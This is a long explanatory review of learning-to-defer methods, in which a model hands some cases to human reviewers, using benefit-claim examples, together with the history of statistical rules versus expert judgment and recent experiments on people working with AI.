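Suppose a valid claim has made-up scores of 0.7 for "valid", 0 for "invalid" and 1.1 for "defer", so the system would currently defer it. If the reviewer was right, the loss is −log 0.335 − log 0.499 = 1.79. If the reviewer was wrong, the loss is only the first term, 1.09. Training depends on how the loss changes as the scores change, so the lower loss does not mean that a mistaken reviewer is better. The table shows one training step of size 1 in each case.

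| | Valid | Invalid | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Starting share | 33.5% | 16.6% | 49.9% |
| New score if the reviewer was right | 1.03 | −0.33 | 1.10 |
| New score if the reviewer was wrong | 1.37 | −0.17 | 0.60 |

If the reviewer was right, the system still defers the claim, though it has also moved towards the correct answer. If the reviewer was wrong, the system decides the claim itself after one step.

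The main advantage of this loss is that it is consistent, meaning the scores that minimise it also give the best possible deferral decisions. If *r* is the reviewer's chance of being right on a given kind of case, the best share for "defer" is *r*/(1 + *r*), and the best share for each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + *r*. Suppose 80% of certain housing claims are valid and the reviewer is right on 95% of them. "Valid" then gets 41%, "invalid" 10% and "defer" 49%, so the system defers. If 60% of self-employment claims are valid and the reviewer is right on 55%, "valid" gets 39% and "defer" 35%, so the model decides.

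Consistency assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any pattern. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves guarantees that also cover imperfect training, but these can be loose. Even if the network can represent the best scores, training that ends with a loss 0.01 above the minimum guarantees only an error rate within 28 percentage points of the best. Real systems usually do much better than this worst case.

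The guarantee also doesn't cover the version that did well in the 200 simulations. That version dropped the first term whenever the reviewer was right, so the classifier learned only from cases the reviewer got wrong. The consistent version only matched the system that compared separate predictions, because its simple classifier was still trained to fit every case.

### Calibration

An office may want to know how likely the reviewer is to be right, as well as whether to defer. At the optimum, that probability is the share of "defer" divided by the sum of the other shares. For the housing claims, this gives 0.487/0.513, or 95%. But the softmax can give "defer" a share above one half, and a share of 60% would imply an impossible probability of 150%.

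Estimates above 100% are common in practice. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated reviewer was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The system's estimate of the reviewer's chance of being right exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images.

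A system can defer the right cases even when its estimates are impossible, since deferral depends only on which score is highest. The estimates matter more when reviewers are scarce, because the office then has to rank cases by how much a review would improve accuracy.

Verma and Nalisnick solve this with a one-vs-all loss, which uses separate scores to predict whether the claim is valid, whether it is invalid, and whether the reviewer would be right. It converts the "defer" score *s* into a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1.1 becomes 75%, while the softmax scores in the table above imply almost 100%. Raising the score to 1.5 gives 82% with one-vs-all and 149% with the softmax.

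In the CIFAR-10 test, the one-vs-all estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average. The softmax estimates were off by 7.6 points, even after Verma and Nalisnick capped them at 100%. The one-vs-all loss is also consistent, and its accuracy was similar or better. But it doesn't give a full set of probabilities that add up to 1, and it may do worse when data are scarce or some answers are rare. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* proposes a modified softmax that also avoids impossible probabilities.

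### Training together or in stages

Comparing separately trained predictions is a form of staged training, in which the office trains the classifier first and then the rejector. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) calculate how much accuracy staged training can lose compared with training both together.

How much accuracy staged training loses compared with joint training depends on how flexible the classifier is. Charusaie and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases for which that type of classifier can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For any type of classifier, there is some combination of cases and reviewer for which staged training loses at least 1/(*d* + 1) in accuracy. A rule that draws a straight line through two measurements has *d* = 3, so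 it can lose 25 percentage points. With *d* = 999, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. A very flexible classifier can do well on every kind of case, so it gains little from specialising in the cases that the reviewer finds hard. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier grew.

Staged training can do better than joint training when few cases include a reviewer's decision. An office might know the outcome of 100,000 claims but have its current reviewer's decisions on only 2,000. Joint training in its basic form can use only those 2,000, whereas staged training fits the classifier to all 100,000. In a CIFAR-10 test with a simulated reviewer, Charusaie and colleagues found that staged training did better when most images lacked the reviewer's answer.

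Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, cite several studies in which joint training was more accurate for the same amount of data. But their paper is about systems that choose between models, and a developer can run every model on every training case. Offices can rarely have every reviewer judge every training case. An office that already has a strong model and few records of its reviewers' decisions should therefore probably start with staged training.

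### Several reviewers

When there are several reviewers, the system also has to choose which one gets the case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) gives each reviewer a separate "defer" score and extends both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to handle multiple reviewers.

In the softmax version, an error about one reviewer can distort the estimates for others. Suppose Ann and Ben are each right 90% of the time. At the optimum, each gets a share of 32.1%, leaving 35.7% for the model's own answers. Ben's estimated accuracy is his share divided by that remainder, which gives 90%. If training wrongly moves 10 points from the model's answers to Ann's share, Ben's estimate rises to 125%, although his share is unchanged. The one-vs-all version avoids this problem in theory because it estimates each reviewer separately. In practice, Verma and colleagues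 found trade-offs.

A larger problem is underfitting, where the classifier fails to learn patterns in the data. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) finds that adding reviewers can damage the classifier, even though an extra reviewer can't in principle make the best system worse, because the system can ignore that person. Underfitting with several reviewers results from the way the loss adds up their contributions, whereas with one reviewer it occurs only under additional conditions.

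This can happen with the softmax loss, which has one term for the true answer and one for each reviewer who was right. On an easy case that one reviewer gets right, training stops raising the true answer's share when it reaches one half. If ten reviewers all get it right, training stops at one eleventh, and the model's answer has the same share as each of the ten options to defer. A small error in the scores can then send an easy case to a person. The guarantee from Mao and colleagues also weakens as reviewers are added. An excess loss of 0.01, which allowed a 28-point shortfall with one reviewer, guarantees nothing with ten.

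*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a replacement loss, PiCCE, which removed the underfitting in tests on synthetic and real-world data. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) describe another fix, which estimates the probability of each answer separately from the usefulness of each expert.

Montreuil and colleagues study systems that also choose what information to give the expert. This suits a benefit office, where a tenancy record might help a new officer a lot and an experienced one very little. Such a system can pick the wrong expert if it uses the natural approach of multiplying one loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of information. Suppose the first expert's expected cost is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with an expensive source, while the second's is 0.20 either way. The system should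 use the first expert and buy nothing. With one common form of the loss, it picks the second, because the expensive source counts against the first expert even though there is no reason to buy it.

### Reviewers who are new to the system

Staff leave, and a system trained on one officer's decisions may suit a successor badly. One approach is to learn from many people how reviewers tend to differ, and then use a few test cases to estimate how a newcomer decides. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a handful of each person's past decisions to generate artificial ones for the remaining cases, and trains the rejector, which decides when to defer, on those. The resulting system performed nearly as well as one trained on complete records, but all ten experts were synthetic. They also had to be moderately skilled, because a system rarely defers to weak experts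 and has little use for a classifier when experts are nearly perfect.

*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses a related method in a system that merges the person's answer with the model's on every case instead of deferring. It groups people by the mistakes they typically make, such as confusing horses with deer, and trains a separate model for each group. A newcomer labels a small test set, 200 images for CIFAR-10, and gets the model for the closest group.

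On CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from 2,571 people, average accuracy rose from 94.0% to 99.3%. But the models alone were right on about 97.1% of the images, so most of the gain came from adding a model that was more accurate than the people. The system also excludes anyone who beats the model on the test set, even though these are the people an office that defers cases would most want to keep. After this exclusion, 2,022 people remained.

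The newcomers' answers were also partly simulated. Pitawela and colleagues measured how often each person confused one class with another, then drew random answers at those rates. A simulated person is therefore as likely to misread a clear photograph of a cat as a blurred one. Real people and models both tend to struggle with the blurred one, so each can correct fewer of the other's mistakes.

### The records that training needs

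To learn from a case, these methods need the facts available to the model, the reviewer's decision and the true outcome. Some of the cases must be ones the model would normally decide itself, because otherwise the system can't learn whether a reviewer would do better on them. Few offices have such records, since a second decision on a settled case costs money and changes nothing for the claimant.

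An office needs fewer labels if it chooses carefully which cases to label. With the method from Charusaie and colleagues, it collects the reviewer's decision only where the existing data still allow different conclusions about when the reviewer errs. Halving the system's excess error takes roughly four times as many labels when cases are chosen at random, but only a roughly constant number of extra labels with this method. The proof assumes that the recorded facts completely determine when the reviewer errs, which is false for any reviewer with private information.

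Selective labels are a more serious problem. Suppose an office learns whether a claim was valid only if the reviewer paid it. In every case with a known outcome, the reviewer paid the claim, and was right exactly when it was valid. A rejector trained on these cases learns where valid claims are common, which is weak evidence of where the reviewer has good judgment.

For example, a reviewer pays 70 of 100 claims, of which 63 prove valid, and refuses the other 30. Judged on the paid claims alone, the reviewer is 90% accurate. Accuracy across all 100 claims could be anywhere from 63%, if every refusal was wrong, to 93%, if every refusal was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that existing deferral methods therefore do not directly apply, and suggest that a system might instead defer cases because the labelled data contains none like them.

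Deferral can also create a gap in feedback after a system goes live. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies systems that receive human feedback only on the cases they defer. If such a system wrongly estimates that it handles council tenancies well, it stops sending them to reviewers and gets no feedback to correct the error. Sending a small random share of all cases to people would reveal the mistake, though some of those reviews would look unnecessary.

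The records may also omit facts that influenced both the decision and the outcome, like the judges' courtroom impressions in the bail example. Researchers call this hidden confounding, and *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) trains a deferral system that allows for it. For example, a patient might appear from the records to have had a 50% chance of getting a certain drug, when the chance was really 30% or 70% because of something the doctor saw. The method considers every probability within such a range and looks for a policy that does well even in the worst case. Someone has to choose the width of the range, because it can't be determined from the records.

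Most methods assume that these difficulties do not arise. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover missing decisions, unavailable experts or experts whose behaviour changes.

### Bias between reviewer and system

The softmax loss treats a reviewer's decision as correct whenever it matches the recorded answer. If that answer came from people with prejudices similar to the reviewers', the system will defer to reviewers most where the shared prejudice is strongest.

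Accurate answers do not guarantee a fair system either. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets, which people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured the gap between how often harmless tweets in African-American English and other harmless tweets were wrongly flagged. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, but 44.9 points for a system that deferred by comparing the classifier's confidence with the reviewer's. With a different reviewer, who was less accurate on tweets not in African-American English, the system's gap was only 15.1 points. An office therefore has to check the combined system for bias, not just the model and the reviewer separately.

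The system can also affect reviewers by changing the mix of cases they see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images showing one, which may be just what a hospital wants.

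Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of galaxy types affects accuracy by asking 226 people recruited online to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth, although the images came from the same pool. They also did worse on galaxies that weren't smooth when those were the common type. After a long run of identical answers, people may have started to doubt themselves and given the other answer when they shouldn't have.

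The participants were not experts, and nobody told them whether they were right, so trained reviewers might behave differently. But every loss in this section assumes that a reviewer's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers, and the result undermines that assumption. If the office moves the boundary, the reviewer accuracy it used to set the boundary may change.

### Benchmark results

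The evidence that joint training works comes mostly from image datasets with simulated reviewers. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10 with a reviewer who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. On average, their softmax loss beat a method that compares separate predictions by 1.0 percentage point. With only 2,000 training images, the gap grew to 7.8 points (70.1% against 62.3%). They deliberately weakened the classifier to leave room for improvement. It was about 90% accurate alone, while a better-trained one could reach 96%.

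A more realistic test used the human labels in CIFAR-10H. The simulated reviewer drew its answer for each image from the labels people had given it, and was 95.2% accurate on its own. The joint system reached 96.3%. The system that compared separate predictions reached 95.1%, no better than the reviewer alone.

However, the joint system used more human effort, deferring 48% of the images compared with 21% for the other system. For every 10,000 images, it made about 120 more correct decisions but needed about 2,800 more reviews, or 23 for each extra correct decision. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of a review. On the tweets, with one of the biased reviewers, the two approaches performed almost equally well, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

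The softmax loss did less well in later tests. Pitawela and colleagues compared their own system with several deferral methods on three collections of everyday images and one of tissue samples.

| Method | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-10H | Fashion-MNIST-H | Chaoyang (tissue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended loss in the style of Madras and colleagues | 83.1% | 81.2% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Comparison of confidence | 97.0% | 97.1% | 80.1% | 86.3% |
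| Softmax loss | 94.9% | 96.7% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| One-vs-all loss | 95.9% | 97.4% | 79.4% | 84.5% |

Comparing confidence beat the softmax loss on all four collections and the one-vs-all loss on three. Researchers often tune rival methods less carefully than their own, and the comparison does not show how many cases each method deferred. Still, these results give an office little reason to replace a working model with a jointly trained one for accuracy alone.

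These results are weak evidence about real reviewers. A typical simulated reviewer has a fixed accuracy on each class of image, never gets tired and has no private information. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives each expert a clear area of expertise, which makes it easier for a rejector to learn where each one excels. Real officers' strengths may depend on things the file doesn't record. The human labels in CIFAR-10H did come from real people, but they were identifying cats and lorries, with no caseload and no claimant to telephone.

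An office could get better evidence by having its own reviewers decide a random sample of claims, including easy ones, without seeing the model's answer. It would also need to establish the true outcome of each claim, including those the reviewers refused. It could then train several boundaries on part of the sample and compare them on the rest. Because the mix of cases can affect reviewers' accuracy, the office would need to measure that accuracy again on the claims the chosen boundary sends them.

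## Statistical rules compared with expert judgment

For about a century, researchers have compared experts with statistical rules on the same cases. Nearly all of these studies cover whole caseloads, so they are only indirectly relevant to deferral, but they are the largest body of evidence on how well experts predict.

### Burgess's parole score

According to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026), the first predictive scores in criminal justice helped parole boards decide when to release prisoners whose sentences had no fixed length. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published one in 1928, using the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons.

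Monachesi (1950) describes Burgess's method in *American Studies in the Prediction of Recidivism*. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of parolees broke parole, but only 12.2% of those with a record of regular work did. Burgess therefore gave a man with such a record one point. He did the same for 21 factors, including criminal record, marital status and national origin, and added up the points without weighting them. These are the results for the 1,000 men from Joliet.

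| Points | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 10–15 | 535 | 15.3% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. Accounts differ on whether they or the score predicted better, because the score needs a cut-off before it gives a yes-or-no answer. The psychologist Paul Meehl reported that the score was right 76% of the time when it predicted success and 69% of the time when it predicted failure. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives 86% and 51%. The Joliet figures produce either pair, depending on the cut-off.

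| Predictor | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, predicting failure below 10 points | 86% | 51% |
| Score, predicting failure below 7 points | 76% | 69% |

With the cut-off at 10, the score matched or beat both psychiatrists at predicting success and failure. With the cut-off at 7, it was slightly worse than they were at predicting success and much better at predicting failure. The score was right for 72% of the men with the higher cut-off and 76% with the lower one, little better than the 72% that would have come from predicting that everyone would succeed. It was much better at ranking the men by risk than at improving yes-or-no predictions.

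Burgess tested the score on the same men he had used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it would be on new cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, consider this bias negligible because the sample was large and Burgess did not tune the weights. The psychiatrists also had an advantage, because they could call a case doubtful and make no prediction, while the score covered every man. Burgess did not report how many cases they skipped.

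### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl collected the available studies comparing expert judgment with statistical rules. Recht sets out the conditions of the comparison. The task must be to choose from a short list of possible answers, as in predicting whether a prisoner will break parole. The expert and the rule must work from the same data, which may include interview notes or the expert's own ratings if someone records them. Each is judged by its average success over all the cases. Meehl thought open-ended questions still needed clinicians.

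Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the statistical rule was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was careful not to generalize too far from these studies. Almost all of them tested predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from a severe mental illness, and only five reported results for individual clinicians.

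In many studies, the experts had more information than the statistical rule. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of several. In one, Theodore Sarbin followed 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades from school rank and an aptitude test, using an equation fitted to earlier students. Counsellors had both figures, results from several other tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the equation. The gap for the 73 men could be due to chance, but the extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage over the equation.

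In a larger study, 14 counsellors interviewed 543 students for 45 minutes to an hour each. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the three who were more accurate might just have been lucky. At Harvard, three members of the dean's office read letters of recommendation and students' own statements. One did better than the equation and two did worse, all by small margins.

Experts in two studies seem to have had trouble combining facts rather than noticing them. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, Wittman built a scale from 30 items, some of them psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character, and weighted them by judgment. The scale correctly placed about 81% of 343 patients into one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. Meehl describes another study in which skilled readers rated specific factors from a client's first interview.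 A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with new clients' later outcomes, while the same readers' overall predictions were no better than chance.

### The meta-analyses

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published the most widely cited meta-analysis. They gathered 136 studies of health or human behaviour, with 617 comparisons, and took the median difference within each study as its result. The rule was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate.

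The size of the "ties" group depends on what counts as a clear difference. Grove and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 on a transformed scale, which corresponds to 50% accuracy against 60%, but only about 90% against 95% near the top of the scale. Recht describes the threshold as about five percentage points throughout, which makes some ties look closer than they were.

In most of the 136 studies, the expert had all the rule's data and more, and the rule never had more data than the expert. Even with the extra data, the experts did not outperform the rules overall, and they did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. The eight studies in which the experts did better had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common, which disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel.

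Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners and reached a similar result. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, the statistical method did better in 52%, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. Statistical methods improved accuracy by 13% across the set. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared ways of combining the same information about each applicant in hiring and university admissions. For job performance, a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later ratings, against 0.28 for experts' overall impressions. The formula's correlation was more than 50% higher, but it still accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in performance.

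Statistical rules usually match expert judgment or modestly outperform it. Even when the two perform equally well, automation may be the better choice because rules are cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

### A rule made from the expert

A statistical rule that imitates an expert can sometimes be more accurate than the expert. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies and found that an equation fitted to a person's past judgments was, on average, more accurate than that person. Such an equation treats identical cases the same way, which people don't always do.

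The calculation splits a judge's accuracy, *r*, into parts:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₛ²) × √(1 − *R*ₑ²).

*R*ₑ is how well the best linear equation predicts the outcome from the recorded facts. *G* is how closely the judge's weighting of those facts matches the best equation's weighting, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from their own weighting reflect something the best equation misses. An equation that applies the judge's weighting with perfect consistency has an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ.

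If *R*ₑ is 0.7 and both *G* and *R*ₛ are 0.8, the equation's accuracy is 0.56. The judge's accuracy is only 0.45 if *C* is zero, and the judge needs a *C* of about 0.26 to match the equation.

A judge who departs from their own equation because of information missing from the file will look inconsistent, and *C* measures whether such departures help. The average result implies that they usually help too little to make up for the inconsistency. In one exception, clinicians estimating people's IQ from their responses to inkblots beat their own equations, but so did students on the same task. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the equations' advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts or novices.

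### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to ignore a rule. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody who knew this would follow the formula. The people who build rules leave out such facts because each one is rare, but together they might affect many cases.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted that an expert who detects a rare fact can outperform a statistical rule. But they wrote that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", as quoted by CogSci Summaries.

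Grove and Meehl support the reply with arithmetic. The expert and the rule are equally accurate when they agree, and exactly one is right when they disagree on a yes-or-no question. If experts were right in most disagreements, they would be more accurate overall, but the studies show that they are not. Experts must therefore be wrong at least as often as they are right when they depart from the rule.

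But experts also disagree with a rule because they weigh ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and these disagreements can make good exceptions hard to identify. Here is an invented caseload of 1,000.

| Cases | Number | Rule right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and rule agree | 800 | 640 | 640 |
| Expert cites a rare fact | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Other disagreements | 160 | 102 | 58 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 730 |

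The rule gets 20 more cases right than the expert. Following the rule except where the expert cites a rare fact would get 774 right, better than either alone. An office that banned these exceptions but otherwise left decisions to the expert would do worst, with 706. Grove and Meehl concede that some overrides could help, and suggest teaching clinicians to override the rule only in clear-cut cases. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

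A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception to a statistical rule, because anyone can verify the injury and everyone knows what it prevents a person from doing. A parole board member who senses that a prisoner has changed can't be sure that the change is real or what effect it would have. Peng and colleagues derive a safe strategy in which one agent overrides another only when it is certain. That strategy would allow an exception for the broken leg but not for the board member's impression.

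At the end of his 1954 book, Meehl proposed recording each time a clinician says "This one is different" and later checking how often such claims prove right. This check measures the effect of deferral from Palomba and colleagues' formula, but only for cases where an expert asks for an exception. For each of these cases, an office would need the rule's answer, the expert's answer, the stated reason and the eventual outcome.

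Collecting enough exceptions to judge the experts' skill might also take years. In the invented caseload, 32 correct exceptions out of 40 are already convincing. If experts were right in only 60% of their exceptions, the office would need about 200 exceptions to have a good chance of distinguishing their skill from a coin toss. An expert who makes ten exceptions a year would take 20 years to reach that number, so the office would have to pool the record across experts or across similar reasons.

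### Recht's argument

Recht argues that the rules' success is unsurprising because Meehl's conditions produce it almost by definition. Suppose the task is to predict whether a benefit claim is valid, with *y* = 1 if it is and *y* = 0 if it is not. Each prediction *p* may depend only on the recorded facts, so claims with identical records get identical predictions. The rule and the expert are then compared by their average score on a measure *S*(*p*, *y*) chosen in advance.

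Now take all the claims with one particular record, and let *q* be the share of them that are valid. Their average score is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

Once the score is fixed, the best prediction depends only on *q*. If the score counts correct answers, the best answer is "valid" whenever *q* is above one half. If the score is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², the best prediction is *q* itself. If the future resembles the past, past rates are good estimates of *q*, so anyone who wants the best average score should count past cases, as a statistical rule does. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of measure determines which method is best.

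Suppose 70 of 100 claims with identical records are valid. A rule that pays them all is right 70 times. An expert who sees only the same record and refuses ten of them on a hunch is right 66 times on average.

The derivation is sound, but it applies to the best possible rule, and an office has to use the one it can build. Recht lists ways real rules fall short, such as too few useful facts, missing data, and populations that change faster than anyone updates the rule. A good expert could therefore beat a bad rule even under Meehl's conditions. Only the studies could show that a tally as crude as Burgess's held up against psychiatrists, and the derivation can't explain why it did.

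A reviewer with information outside the record can make different predictions for cases whose records are identical. Suppose a reviewer telephones the employer in each of those 100 cases. In 50 of them the employer confirms the claimant's story, and 48 of these claims are valid. In the other 50 the employer does not, and 22 are valid. The reviewer pays the first group, refuses the second and is right 76 times. A rule using only the record would do best by paying everyone, and would be right 70 times. If the groups had contained 42 and 28 valid claims instead, the calls would not have improved the decisions, because most claims in both groups would have been valid and paying everyone would still have been best.

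Meehl would have had the reviewer write down the employer's answer and add it to the rule's inputs, and the rule would then get 76 right as well. This works for facts that come up often enough to count, but not for rare ones such as a broken leg. It can use more kinds of facts than it could in 1954 because, as Recht notes, language models can now process detailed health records.

The studies in which experts had extra information show that it does not guarantee better predictions than a statistical rule's, since people can lose more accuracy by combining facts badly than they gain from having more of them. But some extra information, such as a student's hobbies, may be of little use in predicting future grades, so those studies are a weak test of a reviewer who can establish a decisive fact by telephone.

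Recht also objects to judging decisions by averages at all, because the person affected cares about one case. Grove and Meehl answer a version of this objection with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once. He would choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five, even though he will never play again. This is a good reply to the claim that frequencies are irrelevant to individuals, but it doesn't answer Recht's further point that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out.

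### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled intuition in people such as fire commanders, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that for intuition to be reliable, the situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however many years they have worked.

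Kahneman and Klein expect statistical rules to outperform expert judgment when the available cues are only weakly predictive, because statistical analysis can detect faint patterns and a rule applies them consistently. They also warn that an expert's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to its accuracy. Professionals may have skill at some of their tasks and none at others, without knowing which.

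If the experts in Grove's 136 studies seldom learned how their predictions turned out, this account would explain why experience and years of training made little difference. Deferral also suffers from a lack of feedback, because selective labels hide outcomes from reviewers as well as from models. If the model decides the predictable claims, a benefit officer also sees fewer of the cases with a regular pattern to learn.

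The officer who phones a landlord about a tenancy doesn't depend on intuition in this way, because the call produces a fact that may settle the claim.

### From the whole caseload to the deferred cases

An expert who loses over the whole caseload can still be the right person for part of it. Let Δ be the expert's accuracy minus the rule's, and *b* the share of cases deferred. Then

Δ(all) = (1 − *b*) × Δ(kept) + *b* × Δ(deferred).

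An expert who is 5 percentage points worse than the rule overall could still be 10 points better on the tenth of cases deferred to her, if she is about 6.7 points worse on the rest. The meta-analyses don't rule this out. Grove and colleagues looked for whole fields in which experts beat rules, not for types of case within one caseload. They also excluded comparisons in which experts could decline to predict and the rule could not, because the experts might have won by avoiding the hard cases. This was right for their purpose, but it removed some of the evidence most relevant to deferral.

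The studies show that we can't presume a person will do better on a case just because the rule is unsure of it. Recht's derivation shows why. If half the claims with a certain record are valid, the rule will be right on half of them, and so will anyone else who has only that record. Sending these claims to a reviewer who sees only the record doesn't reduce accuracy, but it wastes the reviewer's time. Deferring to a reviewer can improve accuracy only if the reviewer knows or can find out something missing from the record, or if the rule works poorly for that type of case, perhaps because it is based on too few past examples.

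If the missing fact comes up often, the office may not need to hand the decision to a reviewer. The reviewer can establish the fact, and the rule can combine it with the others, as Wittman's scale did with psychiatrists' impressions. When a fact is too rare for any rule to include, a person still needs to be able to act on it.

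## Laboratory experiments on people working with models

Meehl and his successors compared experts with statistical rules, each working alone. In more recent experiments, people work with a model, and researchers compare the pair with the person alone and the model alone. Most of these experiments test advice, and only a few test deferral.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, the model did alone, and the two did together.

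The results are expressed as Hedges' *g*, which makes tasks with different scoring systems comparable by dividing the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, people working with models did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. On a task where accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. People working with models did do better than people working alone, by a *g* of 0.64.

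| Experiments | *g* against the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (such as writing a text) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Model better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than model alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks probably is not. Assessing benefit claims, deciding on bail and reading X-rays are all decision tasks.

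The results differ most strikingly by whether people or the model did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the model 73% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the model again 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model.

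A simpler explanation may be that people tend to start from their own answer and improve on it somewhat with advice. If they were better than the model, any improvement puts the pair ahead of both, but if the model was better, the same improvement may still leave the pair behind it. Advice helped people more with the hotel reviews, where they gained 14 points, than with the birds, where they gained 9. Only the bird result counts as complementarity, because people began ahead of the model on that task.

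The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. All the models date from before mid-2023, and most were classifiers far weaker than current systems.

The meta-analysis's main limitation for deferral is that in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and model in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against showing someone the model's answer on every case and expecting this to combine the strengths of both, but it contains almost no evidence about sending people only some of the cases.

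### Newer models and the effect of feedback

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

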